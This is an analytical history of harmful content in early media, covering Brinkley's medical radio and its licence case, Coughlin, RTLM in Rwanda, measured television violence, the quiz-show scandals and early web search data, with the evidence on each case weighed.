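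On 1 April 1930 he dealt with 44 patients and told 34 of them to buy between one and four of his preparations. Even if he took the full hour and a half, each patient got about two minutes. He advised a woman called Tillie to take Women's Tonic numbers 50, 67 and 61 for three months. He told a correspondent from Dresden, Kansas, that the trouble was probably gallstones, immediately corrected this to kidney stones, and recommended three numbered remedies and a lot of water.

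From February to April 1930 the station took in $37,901. The druggists' association supplied 73% of this, the hospital 17% and everyone else 9%. Robb puts the hospital's payments at $5,000 to $7,000 a month, which conflicts with the $6,500 recorded for all three months. On either figure, more than 90% of the station's income came from Brinkley's own businesses.

Congress had created the Federal Radio Commission in 1927 and told it to grant and renew licences only where this served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The commission heard KFKB's case from 21 to 23 May 1930 and refused to renew its licence from 13 June. It held that prescribing for unseen patients endangered public health, and that Brinkley ran the station purely in his own interest. The station stayed on the air while he appealed.

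His lawyers argued that the refusal was censorship, which the 1927 Act forbade. Robb rejected this because the commission had not examined any programme before its broadcast. It had only considered the station's past conduct in deciding its future, and since frequencies were scarce, it had to consider the quality of the service. This distinction is narrow, because the threat of losing a licence can silence a broadcaster as effectively as a censor can. The court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the commission's findings, and did not decide afresh whether Brinkley was dangerous. It upheld the findings while accepting that much of what KFKB broadcast was entertaining and harmless.

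Brinkley lost his Kansas medical licence as well, in 1930. He sold KFKB and built a new station, XER, in what was then Villa Acuña, Mexico, across the Rio Grande from Del Rio, Texas. It went on the air in October 1931 with 50,000 watts, ten times KFKB's power, and its successor XERA eventually used as much as 500,000. At night its signal covered much of the United States. In 1934 Congress banned unlicensed studio links to foreign stations that broadcast back into the country, but Brinkley got round this by sending recordings over the border. Mexico closed the station in 1941, after North American governments agreed on the use of frequencies.

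Norman Baker, whose Iowa station had advertised a worthless cancer cure, lost his licence in 1931 and also moved to Mexico, where he opened a station in Nuevo Laredo. Astrologers, including Rose Dawn, a regular on Brinkley's station, used the border stations to sell horoscopes by post to American listeners.

This is the clearest case of displacement in any early medium. Brinkley kept the same trade, his destination is known, and his new transmitter was more powerful than the old one. There is no count of patients or sales before and after the move, so nobody can say whether the refusal in Washington reduced the harm at all. It may have, since he had to leave his hospital and his network of druggists behind. Ending the broadcasts took another ten years and the cooperation of a second government.

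### The regulator after Brinkley

The Federal Communications Commission replaced the Radio Commission in 1934. Lichty and Topping count 87 licences that it revoked or refused to renew from then until 1971, against more than 40,000 that it issued or renewed, a rate of at most about one in 460. False advertising and indecency were each cited as a reason only once. The count excludes the cases of Brinkley and Baker, which came before 1934.

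Such low numbers could mean that the commission tolerated almost anything, or that stations were so afraid of it that they gave it little to punish. There is some evidence that the White House and broadcasters stopped doubtful material before the regulator had to. *The March of Time*, which began on CBS in 1931 and dramatised the week's news with actors who imitated real people, was restricted twice without anyone losing a licence. In January 1934 the White House asked announcers to stop imitating Franklin Roosevelt's voice, and the programme left the president out for 34 months. After war broke out in Europe, broadcasters barred imitations of important people and dramatised treatment of controversial subjects, and the programme went off the air until NBC made an exception for it in 1941.

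Networks and sponsors were therefore also gatekeepers. Benny's sponsor wanted to sell jelly to families, so it had good reason to avoid offending them. This limited obscenity much more than it limited advertising, which paid for the programmes.

### Missing aviators and Martians

*The March of Time* also caused one of the first recorded cases of listeners mistaking a broadcast imitation for the real thing. The pilot Amelia Earhart and her navigator disappeared over the Pacific on 2 July 1937, and six days later the programme re-enacted their flight. A radio operator in Hilo, Hawaii, told officials he had heard Earhart talking to ships at sea, but he had most probably picked up CBS's relay of the play. His report briefly revived hopes of finding the flyers.

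The better-known case came on 30 October 1938, when Orson Welles, who had acted in *The March of Time*, broadcast a version of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* that opened as a series of news bulletins about a Martian landing in New Jersey. Newspapers reported a nationwide panic. In *The Invasion from Mars* (1940), the psychologist Hadley Cantril estimated that six million people heard the play, 1.7 million of them (28%) took it for news, and 1.2 million of those (about 70%) were frightened or disturbed. His book became a standard work on the power of radio.

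The media historians Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow reassessed the evidence in 2013. On the night of the broadcast, a ratings company had telephoned about 5,000 households. Only 2% said they were listening to Welles, and none described the programme as a news broadcast. Far more were listening to a ventriloquist, Edgar Bergen, on NBC. Cantril had relied on an opinion poll taken about six weeks later, when people had read about the panic and could misremember having been part of it. He had also grouped together listeners who said they were frightened, disturbed or excited, and his team chose most of its interviewees because the play had upset them. Pooley and Socolow blame the legend on newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio and could use the story to make their rival look irresponsible. That motive is plausible, since publishers had spent the early 1930s trying to stop radio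 stations from broadcasting news.

The ratings survey is also limited, because it reached only people with telephones and would have missed listeners who switched over from Bergen partway through, who were the most likely to be confused. Some people certainly were frightened, but there is no good evidence of a mass panic, and the alarm about radio's power over its audience was largely a moral panic. Cantril's figure of 1.2 million should not be used to measure radio's effects.

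### Germany before and after January 1933

Economists have found firmer evidence of radio's effects by comparing places with good and poor reception. Hills and distance weaken a signal, so people in some places can hear a station that people in similar places cannot. If voters or criminals behave differently where reception is good, and nothing else about those places explains it, the broadcasts probably caused the difference.

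Maja Adena and colleagues, in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), applied this method to the elections that brought Hitler to power and kept him there. They predicted signal strength in each district and used radio subscription records to check that a stronger signal meant more listeners. Before 1933, German radio broadcast political news that favoured the democratic government, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could receive it. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of radio at once. By the election of 5 March, the effect had reversed, and better access to radio helped the Nazis. Their share of the national vote rose from 33% in November 1932 to 44%, although radio explains only part of that rise, since the regime was also beating and jailing its opponents.

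In the German case, the effect of radio reversed when different people took control of broadcasting. The case is valuable because so little else about radio changed in those five weeks. The transmitters and most of the listeners were the same.

Once the dictatorship was established, broadcasts also increased denunciations of Jews and antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer* in places where antisemitism had historically been strong, but had the opposite effect where it had been weak. This is hard to reconcile with the idea, common at the time, that radio could persuade any listener of anything.

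### Father Coughlin

Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began broadcasting sermons in 1926. After the Depression started, he talked mostly about economics and politics, and by the mid-1930s about 30 million people heard him each week. He supported Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 he was calling him "anti-God" and a puppet of bankers and communists. Later in the decade he became openly antisemitic and sympathetic to fascism.

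Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, estimates how Coughlin's broadcasts affected votes. He calculated how strongly each American county received the stations that carried Coughlin in 1936, and how strongly it would have received them over flat land. He then compared counties that would have had the same signal over flat land, so that any differences in their actual signal came from hills and mountains. These differences were unrelated to how the counties had voted in the past. A one-standard-deviation increase in Coughlin's signal lowered Roosevelt's share of the vote by 2.4 percentage points. The effect was larger in counties with more Catholics, and stations that did not carry Coughlin had no such effect.

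A second method gave a similar result. Coughlin turned against Roosevelt between 1933 and 1936, but his transmitters hardly changed, so Wang also measured how each county's vote shifted from 1932 to 1936. Roosevelt lost ground where people could hear Coughlin well. Coughlin cannot have picked the station locations to attack Roosevelt, because the stations were already there when he still supported him.

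Coughlin's broadcasts did not change who won in 1936. Roosevelt took 61% of the vote, and the third-party candidate Coughlin backed took about 2%. The estimated effect on Roosevelt's vote was about 3 points in both 1940 and 1944, when Coughlin's influence on the air was fading or gone. Wang calculates that Roosevelt would have lost thirteen of the states he won in 1944, and therefore the election, if exposure had been one standard deviation higher everywhere, but no real broadcast raised exposure everywhere at once. The evidence that the effect lasted is also weaker than the evidence for 1936, because the check that uses Coughlin's change of mind covers only the years up to the 1936 election.

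The more serious findings concern the late 1930s. Cities with one standard deviation more exposure to Coughlin were about 9 percentage points more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organisation, in 1940. More exposed counties bought 17% fewer war bonds per head in 1944. Joining the Bund was far short of violence, but these are effects on people's actions, not just on what they told pollsters.

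### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

Hard-line politicians from Rwanda's Hutu majority set up the radio station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which began broadcasting in July 1993. It played popular music and took calls from listeners, and it soon became the country's most popular station. After Rwanda's president was assassinated in April 1994, extremists seized the government and began killing the Tutsi minority. RTLM called for the Tutsi's extermination, told listeners that the authorities would not punish killers, and sometimes broadcast the names and whereabouts of people to attack. At least 500,000 Tutsi died in about a hundred days.

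Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used the way Rwanda's hills block radio signals, as Wang did with America's. He estimated what fraction of each village could receive RTLM, a station that called for genocide, and compared this with the number of villagers whom local courts later prosecuted for violence in the genocide. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 people for organised violence, mostly in militias, and 432,000 for less organised attacks. A one standard deviation increase in reception raised participation by 12 to 13%. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect.

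Militia violence also rose in a village when its neighbours had better reception, even if the village itself had none. Yanagizawa-Drott combines the two effects and attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the station. About 22,000 of them took part in militia violence, and the broadcasts reached 16,000 of those through neighbouring villages. The station would account for nearly 30% of militia violence but about 7% of other violence. This fits what perpetrators told interviewers, that broadcasts moved a few local leaders who then went from place to place recruiting others in person.

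In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus had already argued that popular accounts greatly exaggerate the importance of the radio station RTLM. Fewer than 10% of Rwandans owned a radio, and the station probably did not reach the whole country, although the killing spread throughout it. Straus compared the dates on which violence started in about two thirds of Rwanda's 145 communes with four guesses at RTLM's range. None explained the dates well, and violence started earliest in several places that included some of the highest and hilliest districts, where reception should have been worst. The international court that convicted the station's founders listed about ten cases in which an attack followed a broadcast naming the target. Straus argued that even twenty times that number would be a tiny fraction of the killings. He concluded that the station's effect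 was marginal but real.

Straus kept this view after the newer estimate appeared. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), a reprint of his longer article, again concludes that radio emboldened hard-liners and reinforced face-to-face recruitment but did not cause the genocide. The two scholars disagree less than their reputations suggest. If the station accounts for 10% of the perpetrators, other causes account for the rest, and both scholars describe radio as working mainly through a small number of local leaders. Yanagizawa-Drott has better evidence on reception, because he modelled the actual transmitters while Straus had to guess. But his method compares villages inside a country where the government was already organising massacres. As Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011) noted of an early version, such an estimate cannot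 disprove Straus's claim that the broadcasts mattered only because of the violence around them.

Gordon Danning, then at a free-speech organisation, challenged Yanagizawa-Drott's study more directly in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018). Danning objected that people who can receive a station do not necessarily listen to it, and that Yanagizawa-Drott, unlike Adena and colleagues, had no data on who listened. Danning also found that knowing a village's radio reception did not help predict violence in villages left out of the calculation.

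The first objection is weaker than it looks. If reception is a poor measure of listening, the error would normally make the station's effect look smaller than it was. The effect would be exaggerated only if villages with good reception had something else that encouraged violence, such as better roads for the militias. The second objection is more serious, but a cause that explains only a tenth of the outcome can be real and still add little to a forecast. In half of Rwanda's villages, the signal covered at most 10% of the area, which leaves few places where a large effect could show up. The figure of 51,000 is the best available estimate, but it would not be surprising if the true number were half that.

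### Amateurs and governments

Even half that number would be far worse than anything the quacks and amateurs of early radio did. Brinkley signed 42 death certificates for patients at his Kansas hospital, and nobody knows how many of those deaths his operations caused or how many other people his numbered medicines harmed. His broadcasts were cruel and fraudulent, but they won customers one letter at a time. RTLM told its listeners to kill, on behalf of people who controlled the army and could promise that nobody would go to prison for it.

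The dates only partly support calling this a case of delayed harm. Rwanda's genocide came more than seventy years after the first regular broadcasts in the United States. But regular broadcasting in Germany began in October 1923, so the medium was nine years old, well within its early period, when Hitler took it over. Coughlin's broadcasts turned openly antisemitic in the late 1930s, soon after American radio's early period ended. The medium's age explains little of the harm. In Germany and Rwanda, the worst harm came when a group that wanted to persecute a minority controlled both the transmitters and the government. Coughlin had transmitters but did not control the government, and he did measurable but much smaller damage.

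Nobody could have foreseen any of this from Lundberg's table, because politics filled 0.2% of the airtime in 1927 and a count of content cannot show who will own the stations later. Regulation might not have helped either. American officials could revoke Brinkley's licence because he was an outsider with no power over them. In Rwanda, Ferdinand Nahimana, who helped found RTLM and gave its journalists scripts to read, had previously run the agency that regulated the country's mass media.

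## Television from the late 1940s

American television grew out of radio. NBC and CBS ran its two biggest networks, the same federal commission licensed its stations, and sponsors again paid for the programmes. It spread faster than radio had. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Television and Juvenile Delinquency* (1956), the country had seven television stations in 1946 and 418 commercial ones by May 1955, when about 28 million households, well over half of the total, owned a set.

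### The first schedules

Lichty and Topping give the number of quarter-hours that the networks devoted to each type of programme in one January week. The shares below cover evenings from six o'clock and leave out smaller types such as news and music.

| Evening network programmes | 1949 | 1952 | 1955 | 1958 | 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | 15% | 19% | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Sport | 17% | 8% | 7% | 2% | 2% |
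| Quizzes and panel games | 9% | 14% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Children's programmes | 8% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Situation comedy | 1% | 6% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Crime, westerns, action and suspense | 1% | 15% | 7% | 22% | 35% |

Sport filled more than 15 hours a week in 1949. Much of it was boxing and wrestling, which suited the heavy cameras of the time because two people in a small ring are easy to keep in frame. Variety shows brought vaudeville comedians and acrobats to the screen. Like early radio, television began with material that already existed. Crime drama took up only half an hour a week, and the networks showed no westerns in the evening.

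Local stations had more time to fill. Dallas Smythe, a communications scholar, led studies for the National Association of Educational Broadcasters in which observers watched whole weeks of a city's television. In New York, drama rose from 25% of airtime in January 1951 to 36% a year later, and to 46% in 1954 according to a follow-up study. Sport filled 10% of airtime in New York in January 1951 and 21% in Chicago that summer. Much of the drama was old Hollywood film, which stations could rent cheaply. In Los Angeles in May 1951, drama filled 55% of the hours when children usually watched, and half of that drama was westerns.

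### Counting violence, 1952 to 2017

Violence on television has a longer run of counts than any other type of content in these media, but researchers changed the definition of violence several times. Smythe's observers counted acts and threats of violence in all kinds of programmes. On New York's seven stations they recorded 5.8 an hour in a week of January 1952 and 6.2 an hour a year later. The total rose by 15%, to 3,421, about twice as fast as the hourly rate, because there was more programming. Children's hours were twice as violent as the rest. In Smythe (1953), *NAEB Monitoring Study No. 5*, the one station in New Haven, Connecticut, had almost the same rate as New York's least violent stations.

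Senate staff used a cruder measure in September 1954. They watched Washington's four stations from 4 to 10 p.m. for a week and counted every programme with a theme of crime and violence. These programmes filled 38¾ of the 168 hours, or 23%. The staff sometimes counted a whole programme when only part of it was violent, but they left out boxing, wrestling and war footage.

The best series of counts of television violence began in 1967, when George Gerbner of the University of Pennsylvania started one for a national commission on violence. *Violence Profile No. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) defines violence as overt physical force that hurts or kills, or that compels people to act against their will on pain of being hurt or killed. Credible threats count, but empty threats and insults don't. Slapstick counts, and so do accidents and natural disasters, because a scriptwriter has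 chosen to injure the character. The team counted episodes, which are scenes of violence with the same participants. A long gunfight between two men is one episode, but a new one starts if a third gunman joins. Each year the team usually taped one week of network drama and comedy, and two pairs of coders independently coded each programme.

Between 1967 and 1979, an average of 71% of prime-time programmes contained violence. The figure varied between a low of 60% in 1973 and a high of 80% in 1976, with no significant trend, but the number of violent episodes per prime-time programme drifted upwards. Among weekend children's programmes, an average of 94% contained violence.

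Newspapers usually reported Gerbner's Violence Index, which is harder to interpret and less informative than the separate percentages. The index adds the percentage of programmes with violence, twice the number of violent episodes per programme, twice the number per hour, the percentage of characters involved in violence and the percentage involved in killing. For prime time in 1979 the sum was 70.3 + 10.8 + 11.4 + 53.7 + about 7, or 153. If the same programmes had contained twice as many violent episodes, the index would have risen by only 22 points, or about 15%.

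Rates of violence were still steady a decade later. Gerbner and Signorielli (1990), in *Violence Profile 1967 Through 1988-89*, found violence in more than 70% of prime-time programmes, at five or six episodes an hour. This rate is not comparable with Smythe's, though the numbers are almost identical, because Smythe divided by hours of all programming, including cookery and news, while Gerbner divided by hours of drama and comedy. If nearly all the violence on New York television in 1952 was in drama, the rate for drama alone was about 16 acts an hour. Smythe also counted individual acts, and one of Gerbner's episodes might contain several.

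Reports differ on whether television violence increased in the 1990s. The cable industry paid for the National Television Violence Study, which researchers at four universities carried out from 1994 to 1997. They counted only force, or a credible threat of it, that was meant to harm a living being, so accidents and disasters no longer qualified. They also covered cable channels and most of the day. *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* (Walsh, 1998) reports that six in ten programmes contained violence. *Tv Violence* (Gladstone, 1998) reports that the share on network prime time and cable rose from half in October 1994 to two thirds in June 1997. But *National Television Violence Study 2* found little change between the study's first two years, so the rise depends heavily on which samples one compares.

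The broadcast networks paid for a rival study at the University of California, Los Angeles, which found a decline. Its researchers judged whether the violence in a programme was a cause for concern in context, so a programme could improve on their measure without showing fewer fights. The Center for the Digital Future's *1997 television violence report 3* (1997) notes that the previous year's report also found some overall improvement, despite some new problems. The level of violence in Gerbner's series, which his former colleagues continued, fell in the 1990s as well. Sitcoms had become more common, as had crime shows built around laboratories and courtrooms, which show fewer violent acts.

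The fall didn't last. By 2015 four of the five measures in that series had reached record levels during the decade, although a smaller proportion of characters took part in violence than in earlier years. The Parents Television Council's *As Nation Contemplates Gun Violence, Prime-time Broadcast Television Programming Embraces It* later found violence in 175 of 287 prime-time network episodes (61%) in November 2017, though the council is a campaign group with an interest in high numbers. Crime drama has also survived. Quartz's *Half of US network TV dramas are about cops* puts series about law enforcement at nearly 20% of scripted network shows in 2019–20, down from a peak of 28.7% five years earlier.

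Violence is therefore a lasting trait of American network television. Its share has gone up and down for half a century without any lasting fall, and its volume has grown. The networks broadcast 119 hours a week in 1949 and 239 in 1961, and cable later added far more. But the trait was not there from the start. A forecast based on the network schedule of January 1949 would have predicted wrestling and comedians. By 1953, Smythe's counts were already a good guide to later programming.

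### The rigged quiz shows

In 1955 an average half-hour quiz show cost $11,400 to make, less than half as much as a half-hour drama. That June, CBS launched *The $64,000 Question*. It was a huge success, and other producers copied it with bigger prizes.

Producers fixed many of these contests. On the NBC show *Twenty-One*, two contestants stood in soundproof booths and chose questions worth one to eleven points, trying to reach 21. The producer, Dan Enright, gave the contestant Herbert Stempel the questions and answers in advance and coached him on when to hesitate and mop his brow. When the audience tired of Stempel, Enright told him to lose to Charles Van Doren, a handsome instructor at Columbia University. In December 1956 Stempel gave a wrong answer about the Oscar-winning film *Marty*, which he had seen and loved. Van Doren, who was also getting the answers, won $129,000. The producers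 of *The $64,000 Question* rigged it more subtly, by finding out what contestants knew and choosing questions to suit those they wanted to keep.

The fraud came out slowly because most people involved had a reason to keep quiet. Stempel told reporters in 1957, but their papers didn't print the story because they feared a libel suit. In August 1958 CBS dropped another quiz, *Dotto*, after a standby contestant found a winner's notebook containing the answers. A New York grand jury then heard from about 150 witnesses, and the district attorney thought about 100 of them had lied. The best evidence came from James Snodgrass, a *Twenty-One* contestant who had sent himself the answers by registered mail before his appearances. He produced the letters at congressional hearings in October 1959. Van Doren confessed at the same hearings on 2 November.

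Rigging a quiz was not yet a crime, so prosecutors could only charge people with perjury. In September 1960 Congress amended the Communications Act to make it illegal, with intent to deceive the public, to give a contestant secret help or fix the result of a contest. The maximum penalty was a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

Quizzes survived, though mostly in the daytime. The networks cut their evening time from 38 quarter-hours a week in January 1958 to 18 in January 1961 but showed more of them during the day, and the total rose slightly, from 167 to 170. The fraud seems to have largely ended. No comparable scheme has come to light on an American network since, although Fox withdrew *Our Little Genius* in 2010, before its first broadcast, over an allegation that a member of the production staff had coached a child contestant.

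Changes in sponsorship were probably another reason, besides the new law. Sponsors had often controlled the quizzes, and their representatives told producers which contestants to keep. In January 1958, 59 of the 111 prime-time programmes each had a single sponsor. Three years later the figure was 25 of 98, because costs were rising and the networks wanted control of their own schedules. A network that sells advertising to dozens of companies has less to gain from any one contestant and more to lose from a scandal. A similar fraud appeared much later in Britain, where the regulator fined ITV £5.675 million in 2008 over phone-in competitions in which viewers had paid to enter without a fair chance of winning.

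Like Lundberg's radio count, Lichty and Topping's tables sort programmes only by subject. They therefore don't show that fraud in quizzes went from common to rare, because the number of quizzes hardly changed.

### Crime, test scores and votes

Violence could be a permanent part of television without doing much harm. To measure television's effects, researchers need places that received it at different times for reasons unrelated to crime or schooling. American regulators created such a difference by accident in September 1948, when the Federal Communications Commission stopped issuing licences while it worked out how to prevent stations from interfering with one another. It did not resume until mid-1952, so cities without stations had to wait while others already had television.

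Karen Hennigan and colleagues used the freeze in *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States* (1982). Television became common in the first group of places around 1951 and in the second around 1955. If it caused crime, crime should have risen in the early group relative to the late one in 1951, and the late group should have caught up in 1955. A recession or a change in policing could produce one of these shifts but is much less likely to produce both. The police figures showed no consistent effect on violent crime, burglary or car theft, but larceny, which is theft without force or a break-in, rose at both dates. Hennigan and colleagues suggest that viewers saw comfortable people and advertisements for things they could not afford, and came to resent having less. If so, respectable programmes and commercials did as much harm as violent programmes.

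This is good evidence against a large immediate effect on violence, but it provides little evidence about children who grew up with television and reached their most violent ages in the 1960s. The epidemiologist Brandon Centerwall argued in *Television and Violence* (1992) that the effect took 10 to 15 years to appear. He compared homicide rates from 1945 to 1974, which rose by 93% among white Americans and 92% in Canada, but fell by 7% among white South Africans, whose government did not allow television until the mid-1970s.

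Three countries are too few to support that conclusion. The legal scholars Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins pointed out that homicide did not rise in the same way in France, West Germany, Italy or Japan after television arrived. In the United States, the homicide rate in the early 2010s was about half what it had been in 1991, while violence on network television was approaching record levels. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center object that such comparisons treat all violence alike. They propose comparing the share of screen violence that involves guns with the share of real violence that does. This is a sensible refinement, but two trends can move together without one causing the other. Television may still have increased violent crime after a delay, but there is little evidence that it did.

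The freeze also let researchers test whether television damaged children's minds. In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores* (2008), Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro used American pupils' test scores from 1965. In cities where television arrived in the early 1950s, the oldest pupils had spent most of their preschool years without it, while younger pupils at the same schools had grown up with it. In cities that got television earlier, both groups had grown up with it. They compared the gaps in scores between age groups across cities, so lasting differences between cities could not distort the result.

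Each extra year of television before school raised average test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. The data rule out a loss of more than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. Gains were largest for children whose families did not speak English at home, whose mothers had not finished high school, or who were not white. The likely reason is that television exposed some children to more English than they would otherwise have heard, while others would have spent the time reading or talking with educated parents.

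Evidence from Italy suggests the opposite. Silvio Berlusconi's commercial network, Mediaset, expanded in stages in the early 1980s. It carried films, soap operas, quizzes and cartoons, but no news programmes until 1991. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), by Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, compared towns that could receive Mediaset before 1985 with similar towns that got it a few years later. Like the radio studies, it relied on hills that blocked the signal.

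When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, his party won roughly one percentage point more of the vote in places that had received Mediaset early, and the advantage lasted for five elections. Biased reporting cannot easily explain the difference, because nearly all of Italy could receive Mediaset by the time it introduced news. The effect was strongest among people who had been small children or elderly when the channels arrived, the two groups that watched most. Those who had watched as children scored lower on literacy and numeracy tests as adults and took less interest in civic life. Durante and colleagues argue that this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's simple, populist language.

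An effect of one point is small, and voting for a particular party isn't a harm in itself. The lower test scores are more troubling, and they appeared decades after the broadcasts. They are better evidence of delayed harm than anything about television and murder, and they came from light entertainment, which a count of violent or fraudulent content would have missed. The American and Italian results may both be right, since preschool children in 1950s America and children watching Mediaset in the 1980s saw different programmes and gave up different activities to watch them.

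### Minow's "vast wasteland"

On 9 May 1961 Newton Minow, the new chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the broadcasters' annual convention to watch their own stations from morning until sign-off. He promised they would see "a vast wasteland" of game shows, formula comedies, westerns, private eyes, gangsters and cartoons. He also said that when television was good, nothing was better.

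Minow's complaint was a largely fair description of the evening schedule. Crime, westerns and action filled 35% of network evenings that January, and situation comedy another 14%. His criticism of game shows was less justified, since they had just shrunk to 5% of evening time. News and documentaries together filled 12%, and documentaries alone had grown from 12 quarter-hours in 1958 to 28. Violent genres were also at a peak when Minow spoke, up from 7% in 1955.

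Minow also worried about television's effect on children, who by then spent as much time watching it as they did in school. The evidence is against him, at least for the period he was describing. The pupils Gentzkow and Shapiro studied had grown up with the programmes he called a wasteland, and their test scores had not suffered. The increase in larceny was a real harm, but nobody has shown that better programmes would have prevented it.

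He warned stations that the commission would no longer renew licences automatically, but he rejected government censorship. The networks seem to have responded for a while. Crime, westerns, action and suspense had fallen to 22% of evening time by January 1964, but rose back to 31% by 1967. Their share fell again to 19% in 1973, although feature films, many of them violent, took up a quarter of evening time that year.

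### The 1952 code and the V-chip

The industry had tried to regulate itself long before Minow spoke. Its trade association introduced a Television Code on 1 March 1952. The association's director of television, Thad Brown, admitted to Congress that one motive was "the shadow of incipient censorship by Government regulation". The code forbade horror for its own sake, detailed brutality and instruction in criminal methods, and stations were to avoid references to the kidnapping of children. Stations that subscribed could display a seal of good practice, and the only penalty for breaking the code was losing that seal.

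By 1955, 252 of the 418 commercial stations subscribed, and the association had never withdrawn the seal from any of them. It had passed 625 complaints back to the stations concerned. The wording was open to dispute. In a Hopalong Cassidy film that NBC's Washington station showed in September 1954, outlaws seized a man and a small disabled girl. Senate staff called this a kidnapping, but an NBC vice-president replied that the outlaws had only held the pair hostage "for a very brief period".

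Violent genres shrank after the code began, from 15% of network evenings in 1952 to 7% in 1955. But live plays and situation comedies were becoming popular in those years, which may explain the drop, and the share of violent genres rose to 35% by 1961 while the code was still in force. WTOP, a Washington station that had refused to join, showed 14¾ hours of crime and violence in the week that Senate staff watched, more than any of its three competitors. That is consistent with some restraint among subscribers, but one week at one station is weak evidence. The code may have done more to keep sex and swearing off the air, but there is no comparable count of those.

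In 1975, under pressure from the commission, the industry added a rule that reserved the first hour of network prime time for family viewing. According to Gerbner's figures, the share of programmes containing violence then fell from 60% in the two previous seasons to 52% between 8 and 9 p.m., but rose from 75% to 82% after 9 p.m. Across prime time as a whole, it barely changed, from 67% to 69%. The samples are small, so either shift could be chance, but the number of violent episodes per programme also fell in the first hour and rose after it. The networks had apparently moved violence an hour or two later. By the autumn of 1976 the share between 8 and 9 p.m. had risen to 72%, and in November a federal judge ruled that the commission had unlawfully coerced the industry into adopting the rule.

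The broadcasters abandoned the whole code in 1983, after the Justice Department challenged its advertising limits as a restraint of trade. *Prime-time television* (2002) found violence in roughly two out of three programmes at any time of day, so by then parents could not avoid it by watching earlier in the day.

In 1996 Congress tried a different approach and required manufacturers to put a V-chip in new televisions. The chip reads a rating in the signal and blocks programmes above a level the parent chooses. Congress gave the industry a year to devise the ratings, and by 2000 every new set with a screen of 13 inches or more had to contain one of the chips. Broadcasters did not have to change what they showed, and only 16% of parents in a Kaiser Family Foundation survey published in 2007 said they had ever used the V-chip.

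It also depended on networks to rate their own programmes accurately. The National Television Violence Study judged the ratings inadequate as early as 1998. In the Parents Television Council's sample from 2017, the networks rated every programme as suitable for 14-year-olds or younger children, and nearly a quarter of the violent ones lacked the "V" label for violence. A chip set to block programmes with that label would have let them through.

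## Sexual content on the early web

The Telecommunications Act of 1996, the American law that required the V-chip, also made it a crime to show children indecent material online. Congress passed it with little reliable information about how much of that material there was or how many people wanted it. Better figures soon came from records of what people typed into search engines. Those figures make sexual content on the web the clearest measured case in any of these media of a type of content whose share fell.

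### What people searched for on Excite

Excite, a popular search engine of the late 1990s, gave researchers three logs of about a million queries each. *Vox Populi*, by Wolfram, Spink and colleagues, compared the queries of 16 September 1997 with those of 20 December 1999, and the same team later added a log from May 2001. Each log covered more than 200,000 users and recorded the words they typed, but not the sites they then visited.

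The team drew a random sample of about 2,500 queries from each log and sorted them into eleven subject categories. The table shows the five most relevant categories.

| Subject of query | 1997 | 1999 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex and pornography | 16.8% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| Commerce, travel, employment and the economy | 13.3% | 24.5% | 24.7% |
| People, places and things | 6.7% | 20.3% | 19.7% |
| Entertainment and recreation | 16.9% | 7.5% | 6.6% |
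| Computers and the internet | 12.5% | 10.9% | 9.6% |

Sexual queries fell from one in six to one in twelve, while commercial ones nearly doubled. In samples of this size, chance can move the sexual share by 1 to 1.5 percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the fall but could explain the small rise after 1999. The 1999 log dates from five days before Christmas, when people were shopping, but commercial queries had the same share in May 2001.

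The level of these figures is less certain than their direction. The sexual category overstates interest in pornography because it included questions about sexual health, which made up many of its queries by 2001. But the team also removed duplicate queries before calculating the shares. If that merged identical searches by different people, the figures understate the sexual share, because the most popular searches were also the most likely to be sexual. Philip Stark, a Berkeley statistician who studied this for the US Justice Department, estimates in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* that 6% of all searches on three large engines in 2005–06 returned at least one pornographic page among the first ten results, compared with 37% of the most popular searches.

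The share of searches that were sexual seems to have kept falling for a while. *Sexual and pornographic Web searching* (Spink, Partridge and Jansen, 2006) put it below 4% by 2005. The logs came from several search engines, as Search Engine Watch's *Business Searching Beats Sex Queries & Who's Handing Out The Query Data* points out, so some of the change may reflect different users. Stark's 6% is broadly consistent with the lower figure, since an innocent search can also return a pornographic page.

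The neuroscientist Ogi Ogas and Sai Gaddam found that 13% of searches between July 2009 and July 2010 were for erotic content, according to Time's *How Much of the Internet Is Porn*. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier drop, though they may have used a broader definition, or the share may have risen again. Ogas also thought that the figure had been 40 to 50% ten years earlier, but the Excite log of December 1999 contradicts this. The drop between 1997 and 1999 is well established, but it is unclear how the share changed after 2001.

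### Share fell, but volume probably did not

Nobody counted all the world's searches in these years, so an estimate of volume has to combine shares from one search engine with totals from another. Tjondronegoro, Spink and Jansen's *A Study and Comparison of Multimedia Web Searching* reports that AltaVista, one of Excite's rivals, received about a billion queries over 42 days in 1998, or about 24 million a day. eWeek's *Search Sites Report Surge In Attack-Related Queries* (2001) described 120 million hits as a roughly normal day for Google. *Google search use up 41 percent from last year* (2006) reported that Google was handling more than 200 million searches a day by April 2006. LocaliQ's *Google Search Statistics* cites an August 2012 report of 100 billion Google searches a month, or about 3.3 billion a day.

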